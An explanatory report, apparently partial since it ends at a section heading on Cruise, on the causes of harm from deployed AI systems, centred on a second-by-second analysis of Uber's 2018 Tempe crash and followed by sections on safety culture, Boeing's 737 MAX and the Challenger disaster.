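# Why deployed AI systems cause harm: weak safety culture, misdiagnosis and situations the model never anticipated

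## What counts as an AI safety failure, and four causes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems steer cars, read medical scans and suggest treatments, and some of them have contributed to deaths and injuries. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator has run 46 special investigations in the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology, and that at least one person died in more than a dozen of those crashes. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly US crashes in which federal filings listed the technology as engaged.

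Such harm has four recurring causes: the organisation that built the system managed risk badly, the people using it stopped checking it, someone acted on a wrong medical diagnosis it gave, or it encountered a situation its builders had not planned for.

Software can also be running before a crash without having caused it. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, jumped a curb at more than 70 mph, hit a brick house and killed a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police the self-driving software was on. Condon reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator all the way down. An open investigation is therefore much weaker evidence that software caused a crash than a finding is.

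### The model and the system around it

Each of these products contains a model, which is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. To build one for a car, engineers gather a very large number of road images, and people label what is in them, such as cars, pedestrians and trees. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels well enough. On the road, the model makes a best guess about images that nobody has labelled. Nobody can collect an example of everything, so it is extremely hard to predict how such a model may fail. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* makes this point about chatbots as well as cars.

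A model cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it only turns an input into a label or a number. Harm occurs when other software acts on that output, for example by braking or failing to brake, or when a doctor uses it to change a treatment. The textbook chapter *Safety* concludes that engineers should treat every model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do not cause accidents.

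In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use "AI system" to mean the whole deployment. Besides the model, the technical side includes the data pipelines, the user interface and the logs. The human side includes the people who chose the objective, the review and approval process, and the incentives of everyone involved. For a self-driving test car, the system includes the person in the driver's seat, her supervisor and the company's rule about phones.

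Such a system can do harm even when every part works. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that American health services used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. The model used each patient's past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice that this proxy introduced it.

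Making parts more reliable does not necessarily make a system safer. *Safety* retells the engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that lets gas out early makes the tank safer, even if its walls are thinner. Improving a model's accuracy is similar to thickening the walls, because it makes mistakes rarer without reducing the damage done by those that remain.

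### Incidents, hazards and layers of protection

Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts an event as an AI incident only if it directly or indirectly causes actual harm, whether to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near-harms, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025).

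This report defines an incident as an event in which a deployed AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. This wider definition is better for studying causes, since luck often decides whether harm occurs. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes the same point about luck to employers in *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004). It adds that near misses are useful to study because witnesses are more likely to tell the truth when nobody got hurt.

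A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. The OECD also applies the word to events, but engineers generally mean a state, which has the advantage that someone can find and remove it before anything happens. The standard example in *Safety* is a delivery robot that is going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians, even though it will hit no one most of the time.

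According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), reports of Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing stopped school buses continued after the company changed the software to prevent it. Federal regulators are now examining nearly 2,900 vehicles to determine whether the fix worked. The hazard can persist for so long because a taxi that passes a stopped bus injures nobody unless a child steps out at that moment.

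Nobody can remove every hazard, so engineers add safety redundancy, an extra layer of protection that can prevent harm when another layer fails. In an automated car, a human watching the road from the driver's seat is one such layer, and a separate emergency brake is another. Losing one layer matters more when the others are weak. In March 2018, an automated Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it, so the car relied more on the human to prevent a crash.

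### Immediate and underlying causes

After an incident, people usually first find the immediate cause, the unsafe act or condition that set it off. HSE's guide *Investigation* gives the example of a vehicle that hits a pipe and breaks it. The impact is the immediate cause, and the underlying causes are the failings that allowed it. Perhaps nobody had trained the driver, maintained the vehicle, or thought about what might hit a pipe in that position. Unless those failings are fixed, a new pipe in the same place will be just as easy to hit.

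In its workbook for employers, HSE says that investigations that find operator error to be the sole cause are "rarely acceptable", because poor training, supervision or equipment design will usually have made the error likely.

The NTSB's verdict on the Tempe crash separates the operator's failure from the company's. The agency named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It then listed the company's contributions, including poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) is therefore slightly wrong to say that the agency declared the safety culture to be the official cause. The paper's larger argument still holds. Uber's software was a test version that its makers expected to fail, so the question is why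 nothing around it caught the failure.

### The four causes

**The designers' safety culture.** Safety culture means the shared values, attitudes, skills and habits that decide how an organisation handles risk. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a much-cited warning, although the software involved was conventional flight-control automation, not a trained model. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing suppressed many of the safety activities around a new subsystem under business pressure, and argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. After a series of fatal accidents, the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

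**The safety culture of those who use it.** Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed hands-free, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road and spotting hazards (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*). WardsAuto reported that in February and March 2024, Ford cars running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia without braking automatically, and three people died. The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

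A private driver has no safety department, so "culture" here means only the driver's habits and beliefs about what the car can do. The car's maker influences those beliefs. According to Condon, Tesla sold its driver-assistance software as Full Self-Driving, then added the word "Supervised" after regulators and car experts complained that the name misled people. In a hospital or a taxi fleet, managers also decide how much checking is done.

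**Misdiagnosis in clinical settings.** Misdiagnosis here means a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis to which an AI system contributed. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a hypothetical phone app that detects early skin cancer. The app gets excellent results in the developer's own trials, and millions of Americans use it to decide whether to see a doctor. But the developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, so it misses cancers on dark skin. Some years later, researchers notice a rise in late-stage diagnoses among Black patients.

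The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on an adviser based on IBM's Watson. The tool drew on treatment guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patient records. According to Raji and Dobbe, the project closed without any doctor being confident enough to use the tool on actual patients. The doctors' distrust was the safeguard that protected patients.

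**Situations the model never anticipated.** A blind spot is a kind of situation that a model handles wrongly, without flagging it, because its design or training data left it out. *AI in open worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) explains that a model trained on labelled examples learns only the features it needs to tell its known categories apart. Its examples of new things a model may then encounter include COVID in chest X-rays and, for automated cars, the OneWheel, a self-balancing board with a single wheel. An X-ray model built before 2020 has no category for COVID, so unless its designers gave it some way to abstain, it will label the image as one of the diseases it was trained to recognise.

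A situation the model never anticipated may still have been anticipated by the people around it. The NTSB found that Uber's software could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, yet the company trained its operators to watch for them.

### Why one event can have several causes

The four causes are different kinds of things. Safety culture, among designers or users, is a background condition that exists long before an accident. A blind spot is a property of the model. Misdiagnosis is a harmful result in one field, and each of the other three can produce it.

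The hypothetical skin-cancer app belongs under all four causes. Its training data included few images of dark skin, which gave it a blind spot. The developer tested it on the same narrow population and released it to millions. Users relied on it in place of a doctor's judgement, and it missed patients' cancers. The Tempe case belongs under three causes, since it did not involve misdiagnosis. Because an incident can have several causes, the shares of incidents by cause need not add up to 100 per cent, and managers may also be at fault when an investigator finds a blind spot.

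Weak safety culture is the vaguest of the four causes, because after an accident almost anything can be cited as evidence of it. The term is useful when it refers to things that somebody could have checked beforehand. In Uber's case, for example, the NTSB pointed out that the self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

The list also has no separate cause for systems that pursue something subtly different from what their designers wanted. Arnold and Toner, who sort failures by their technical character, give these systems their own class. The health-cost model is a clear example, and it fits the four causes only awkwardly. It probably belongs under the designers' handling of risk, where Kroll and colleagues also place it.

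All four causes concern unintended failures. Attacks and deliberate misuse belong to security, which protects a system from hostile people, whereas safety protects people and their surroundings from the system. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* draws the line in about the same place. The same weakness can matter to both. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a model read it as a speed limit, and fog or a tilted sign can defeat the same kind of model with no attacker present, as *Safety* describes. Only the failures without an attacker count as safety failures here. Much of what people loosely call misuse also counts. The NTSB used that word for the BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia, who was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, but such inattention is a common safety failure.

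## The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She died at the scene. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a test route that Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. A 44-year-old employee, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software got something wrong.

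The conditions were ordinary. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was walking away from the median, from the car's left to its right. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to it, but the median also had a brick path that looked like a walkway. The city of Tempe replaced the path with rocks after the crash. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests.

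### What the software recorded

The automated driving system had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When these sensors detected an object, the software labeled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. For most labels, the software also assigned the object a goal. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from its goal and earlier positions. If that path crossed the car's own, the software slowed the car or steered it away.

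The car logged these steps, and the NTSB used the log to reconstruct the last seconds. Every label in the table refers to Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Radar detects her first |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's way | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way | |
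| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Car is about 243 feet away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her on the right |
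| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Software registers an emergency and holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | 39 | | | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | | | Operator brakes |

From 1.5 seconds onwards, the software was slowing the car slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction, not for Herzberg.

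### Why the predictions were wrong

Until the last second and a half, the software kept wrongly predicting either that she was standing still or that she was travelling along the next lane. Both predictions came from rules in its design.

The "stationary" predictions occurred because the software discarded the object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's label. That left it with a single position, which gives no information about speed or direction, so it treated the object as motionless. The discarded positions covered several seconds in which the person moved steadily towards the car's lane.

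When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal assigned to that label determined the predicted path. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane, the goal was to follow that lane, so the software predicted that Herzberg would travel alongside the car. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an object partly in the car's lane, classified it as unknown and stationary, and planned to pass it on the right. But Herzberg was walking to the right, and three tenths of a second later she was fully in the car's path, so the plan could no longer work.

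The software never labeled the victim a pedestrian. Even that label might not have led it to predict that she would cross, because outside crosswalks it did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if the label stayed the same for long enough.

In its later, more careful analysis, the NTSB wrote that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk, and it treated the wrong labels as a separate failure. That account fits the software's rules better than the common summary that the software could not recognise a jaywalker. One passage in the NTSB's report does support that summary, because it blames the missing pedestrian label on the missing crosswalk. The investigators did not explain why the label kept changing, though the bicycle she was pushing is an obvious possible cause.

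### What the software did in an emergency

Uber's engineers had set two limits on automatic braking. The car could brake no harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. The rate at which braking built up, called jerk, could not exceed 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). A low limit on jerk makes the brakes come on gently. If avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit, the situation counted as an emergency.

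In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting, a delay Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and to look for another path, and it gave the operator time to take over, although no alarm sounded when the second began. Uber added the delay because its unfinished software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to make violent manoeuvres in response. The worry was reasonable, because other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months, according to the company's records.

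If the danger remained after the second was up, the software braked only if it calculated that braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard to make a crash less severe, because Uber was relying on the operator to do that. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might make technical sense in a test system, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

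### How much difference braking would have made

A short calculation suggests that the second in which the system suppressed braking did not kill Herzberg. The calculation is the author's own, but it uses the speeds and limits in the NTSB's report.

When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The logged speeds over the remaining 1.2 seconds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. Suppose the software had started braking then, with no pause and no rule against braking only to make a crash less severe.

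If the full 7 m/s² of braking had been available at once, the speed v at impact would follow from the formula for constant braking, v² = v₀² − 2ad, where v₀ is the starting speed, a the deceleration and d the distance. That gives v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22, or about 65, so the car would have hit her at about 8 metres per second (18 mph).

But the jerk limit meant the brakes could not reach full force at once. When deceleration builds up at a steady rate j, the car's speed after t seconds is v₀ − jt²/2 and the distance covered is v₀t − jt³/6. With j at 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, but the car covers the 22 metres in 1.22 seconds. It would have hit her at 35 mph.

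After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the car would have reached full braking in 0.35 seconds, after travelling 6.6 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 15.4 metres would have cut the impact speed to 24 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Car's energy at impact, compared with the real crash | Delay in reaching her |
|---|---|---|---|
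| None (what happened) | 39 mph | 100% | |
| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (original limits) | 35 mph | 80% | Less than 0.05 seconds |
| 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (later limit) | 24 mph | 37% | 0.2 seconds |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph | 21% | 0.4 seconds |

The last column matters because Herzberg was nearly clear of the car. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only 2.1 more feet, which takes a little under half a second at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second. Immediate full braking would have given her nearly enough time to get across, while braking under the original jerk limit would have given her almost no extra time.

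These are rough estimates, calculated as if the brakes responded perfectly and she kept walking at the same pace. By these estimates, removing both the one-second pause before braking and the rule against braking only to soften a crash would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph, unless Uber had also loosened the jerk limit. Removing just one of the two rules would have cut it by even less. With the pause still in place, braking could have started only 3.5 metres from her, and even the full 7 m/s² would have left the car doing 37 mph when it hit her.

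Predicting her path earlier would have helped far more. From about 44 mph, the car could stop in roughly 42 metres within the original braking limits, and it was that far from her about 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had worked out by then that she was crossing, it could have stopped the car in time without exceeding those limits. The situation would not have met Uber's definition of an emergency, so the software would not have paused before braking either. At 3.9 seconds before impact, with 74 metres to go, steady braking at 2.7 m/s², well under half the limit, would have been enough.

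The two choices that spoiled the prediction therefore mattered most. The system discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, and it did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Even if it had braked that hard the instant the emergency rules applied, it would have stopped only about a metre short of her.

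It is harder to say which of the two prediction rules contributed more to the crash, because Uber changed both afterward and no published test separates their effects.

### Volvo's own emergency brakes

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving but switched off when Uber's system took over. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the two reasons Uber and Volvo offered. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake controller also had no way to prioritize one system if both sent braking commands.

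Both problems were real and solvable. When Uber returned to the road nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would take priority.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done that night, running 20 versions of the crash with different walking speeds and angles for Herzberg. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

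These results may be a little generous. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. According to Volvo's specification, the pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, so the Tempe crash was at the edge of its range.

Physical tests support the same conclusion, however. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, had earlier found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded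 by insurers, also thought the system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. That system would brake for a pedestrian even when it could not avoid hitting her, but Uber had replaced it with software that would not brake in that situation.

### The operator

Uber's safety case depended on the person in the driver's seat. She was supposed to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Her three weeks of training had included practice with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and she had driven this loop 73 times with the software in control. Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

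Records from the streaming company show that the operator's phone played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. on the night of the crash, which covers the whole trip. A camera inside the car recorded where she was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the final three minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue where the crash happened one lap later.

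The operator looked down for the last time about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up again with about one second left. She later told investigators that she had been using the tablet operators used to report problems to Uber's engineers, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the previous 19 minutes.

The car was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve do not usually look far outside their own lane, so even a careful one might have missed her at first. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight and Herzberg was entering the lane next to it. The hardest braking the road allowed would have stopped the car from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. To stop in time, a driver therefore had to brake within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's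 first detection. From these figures, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The car's dashboard video seems to contradict this because the camera made the street look much darker than it was, and Herzberg emerges from darkness only about two seconds before the impact. Four nights later, police put an officer of similar height and clothing at the roadside with a bicycle. A colleague driving the Uber car could see her when the car was still 637 feet from the crash site. He was driving at 5 mph and knew that she was there, so the test overstates how far away an ordinary driver could have seen her, but 637 feet is far more than the 243 feet at which an attentive driver should have spotted Herzberg.

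The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that sets in when people come to expect a machine to work. Complacency explains why her attention might have drifted, but it is a less complete explanation for a television show that began before the trip did. The agency also described her behaviour as deliberate.

### The company around her

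Uber had known that people in its test cars might stop paying attention, and it banned operators from using phones in the driver's seat. The ban was on posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe. According to the NTSB's report on how Uber ran its tests, the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, any phone use while operating a test car was in the most serious category of offence, punishable by dismissal.

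Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, contrary to its own policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

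Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to note anything odd the software did. In September and October Uber cut this to one, so the operator in Tempe was alone. The company said that the new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. A second person might also have seen Herzberg, and would have made it awkward for the operator to watch television. The change also gave the remaining operator more to do, since using the tablet meant looking away from the road.

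The decision looks worse given the software's design. Uber had limited its own emergency braking because it was counting on the operator, and it had switched off Volvo's. It then removed one of the two operators in each car and barely checked on the one who remained.

Nobody at the company was responsible for noticing the combined effect of these decisions. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience of safety management. The division had no formal safety plan. Instead, it had Uber's list of corporate values, one of which began "We make bold bets." The division had a technical team for system safety, according to the NTSB, but no team for the safety of the testing itself.

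Uber did not enforce some of its other rules. It required drug tests before employment, at random and after any crash, yet the operator never took one, even on the night Herzberg died, when the operator's supervisor came to the scene. A police specialist examined the operator there and saw no signs of impairment. Uber's only policy on fatigue was a reminder it had emailed to supervisors a month earlier. Macrae, drawing on Uber's internal documents and press reports, adds that new software could go onto public roads without first passing a fixed set of track tests, and that staff who saw a danger had no power to stop the testing.

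### The warning five days earlier

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the division's testing-operations group, sent senior executives an email warning that the software was dangerous and the backup drivers were poorly trained, according to Efrati, in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. The technology news site The Information published the email nine months after the crash. It was 890 words long and also went to company lawyers, according to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*.

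Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry* quotes some of what Miller wrote: "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February." He complained that operators who repeatedly drove badly rarely lost their jobs, and he asked for a second operator in each car. When Gizmodo asked Uber what it had changed since the crash, the company replied with a general statement about its commitment to improving safety.

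Miller's numbers do not match those Uber gave to investigators. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, but the company's records listed only 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car struck something in only two.

The most likely explanation is that Uber and Miller were counting different things. Uber's list covered only cars that were driving themselves, while Miller blamed both the operators' driving and the technology, and may have included every scrape. If so, the official record left out much of what alarmed Miller, an insider.

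Miller's warning is evidence of what managers could have known. The federal investigation later independently identified the problems he described, weak discipline and too few people in the car. But he did not predict this particular failure, and five days is very little time for a large company to act on an email.

### The probable cause

The NTSB published its conclusions in November 2019. Besides the operator's distraction, which it named as the probable cause, it listed three failings by Uber that contributed to the crash:

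- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- no adequate means of dealing with operators' automation complacency

The agency traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. A blood test had found methamphetamine at a level that can severely affect judgement. The final factor was insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department, which did not require companies to apply for permission before testing automated cars with an operator on board. Investigators ruled out fatigue, mechanical faults and a lack of operator training.

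This list includes the software's mistakes only indirectly, as part of Uber's poor assessment of risk, because the agency expected a test system to fail and judged the company on its safeguards. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, called the collision "a crash that was predictable and avoidable."

Federal rules also keep the agency's investigations separate from questions of legal liability, so a finding of probable cause is not a verdict of guilt. The argument over who deserved the blame continued elsewhere.

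### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It carried out an internal review, hired outside consultants to do another, and resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had reversed nearly all of the design choices described above. The software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had removed the one-second pause. The car would now brake hard even if it could only soften a collision, and the brakes could come on four times as fast. Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on throughout.

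Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company told the NTSB that the new version correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. The software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

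This result agrees with the braking arithmetic, since an early prediction makes the emergency rules irrelevant. But it is weak evidence that the software had become safe, because Uber ran the test itself, on a single scene that its engineers had strong reason to get right. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

Uber also reported that dropping the pause had not led to more false alarms or needless hard braking. Concern about those problems had been the reason for the pause, but the finding came from cars driving slowly round a single mile of road. The lower speed also made the cars much safer. By the same arithmetic as before, a car doing 25 mph needs only about 16 metres to stop under the original braking limits, so the 22 metres left in Tempe would have been enough.

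Uber changed its supervision just as thoroughly. Each car again carried two people, now called mission specialists. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in that seat. Each operator signed the phone policy, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

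Uber also set up a safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and hired people with long experience of safety management to run it. They began to build a safety management system, which the division had lacked. Such a system is a formal way for the whole organisation to set policy, assess risks, check that controls work and train people. When they presented the plan to the NTSB in May 2019, more than a year after the crash, the work was at an early stage, and the head of operational safety expected it to take four or five years.

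## Safety culture in the organisations that build AI

Safety management systems, like the one Uber set out to build in 2019, come from aviation, while the broader idea of a safety culture comes from nuclear power. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Five years later they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and get each safety issue the attention it warrants.

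The word "overriding" makes this a demanding definition. Nearly every company says it values safety, and saying so is easy. Better evidence comes from what people chose when safety would have taken more time or money.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines safety culture in AI as the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators. This definition leaves out skills and habits, which also matter because a team can care deeply about safety and still not know how to respond to a crash.

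A safety management system is the formal counterpart of a culture. It has four parts:

- Safety policy: managers write down what they are trying to prevent, who is responsible for it and who may stop work.
- Risk management: before each change, someone looks for the hazards it could create and chooses controls for them.
- Safety assurance: someone checks that the controls work in practice, for instance by watching the recordings from a camera meant to catch drivers using their phones.
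- Safety promotion: staff learn the rules and how to report a problem, and managers tell them what came of earlier reports.

A company can have written safety procedures and still have a weak safety culture. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), had a written plan for responding to crashes, but its staff abandoned it on the night of a serious crash.

### How a culture becomes a technical hazard

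An organisation's attitudes injure people only through its decisions about a machine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retraces a well-documented example, Boeing's 737 MAX, from the congressional investigation and other accounts.

To compete with the updated A320 that Airbus had announced, Boeing had to either design a new aircraft or modify the 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and regulators could certify the result as a variant of the old aircraft, which spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. But the new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

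The protections then weakened one at a time. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only on the rare occasions when the nose was pitched steeply upward. During development, it gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing judged each change acceptable, and each may have been on its own, since software with little authority can tolerate a bad sensor and more powerful software can be safe if it compares several good ones. Together, the changes meant that a single fault could make the software push the nose down repeatedly.

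Reviews of individual changes will miss a combination like this unless someone is responsible for reviewing all the changes together. Uber, which had no safety department before the Tempe crash, had the same problem with its decisions about brakes and operators.

Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, raised concerns about the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but their managers overruled them. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. Faulty sensor data then activated the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

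### Normalisation of deviance

A run of good luck can make unsafe practices look safe. People depart from a safe practice, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they stop seeing it as a departure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance" after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

On the shuttle, the departure concerned the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers openly documented that the seals were eroding in flight, but people at NASA gradually came to see each safe return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the seals could fail in the freezing weather. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof had by then reversed, so those who wanted to wait had to show that the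 launch was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

The 24 earlier shuttle flights, all of which had returned safely, were weak evidence of safety. If the risk of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 flights without one would still have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38 per cent. The record was an even weaker guide to the risk that morning, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold.

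In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were experienced, followed the procedures and sincerely believed that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues contrast these people with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows the danger and decides that the profit is worth it. A company can deter a calculating manager with penalties, but penalties do little to deter people who think they are following the rules.

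They identify four mechanisms behind the drift:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay.
- People take past success as proof of safety.
- The division of labour keeps information from those who could act on it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy.
- Outside overseers grow close to the industry they oversee.

Boeing fits the last of these very well, but it fits the idea as a whole less well than NASA does. MCAS was new, so people had no long series of warnings and safe flights to get used to, and most of the drift happened during design.

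### The Cruise crash

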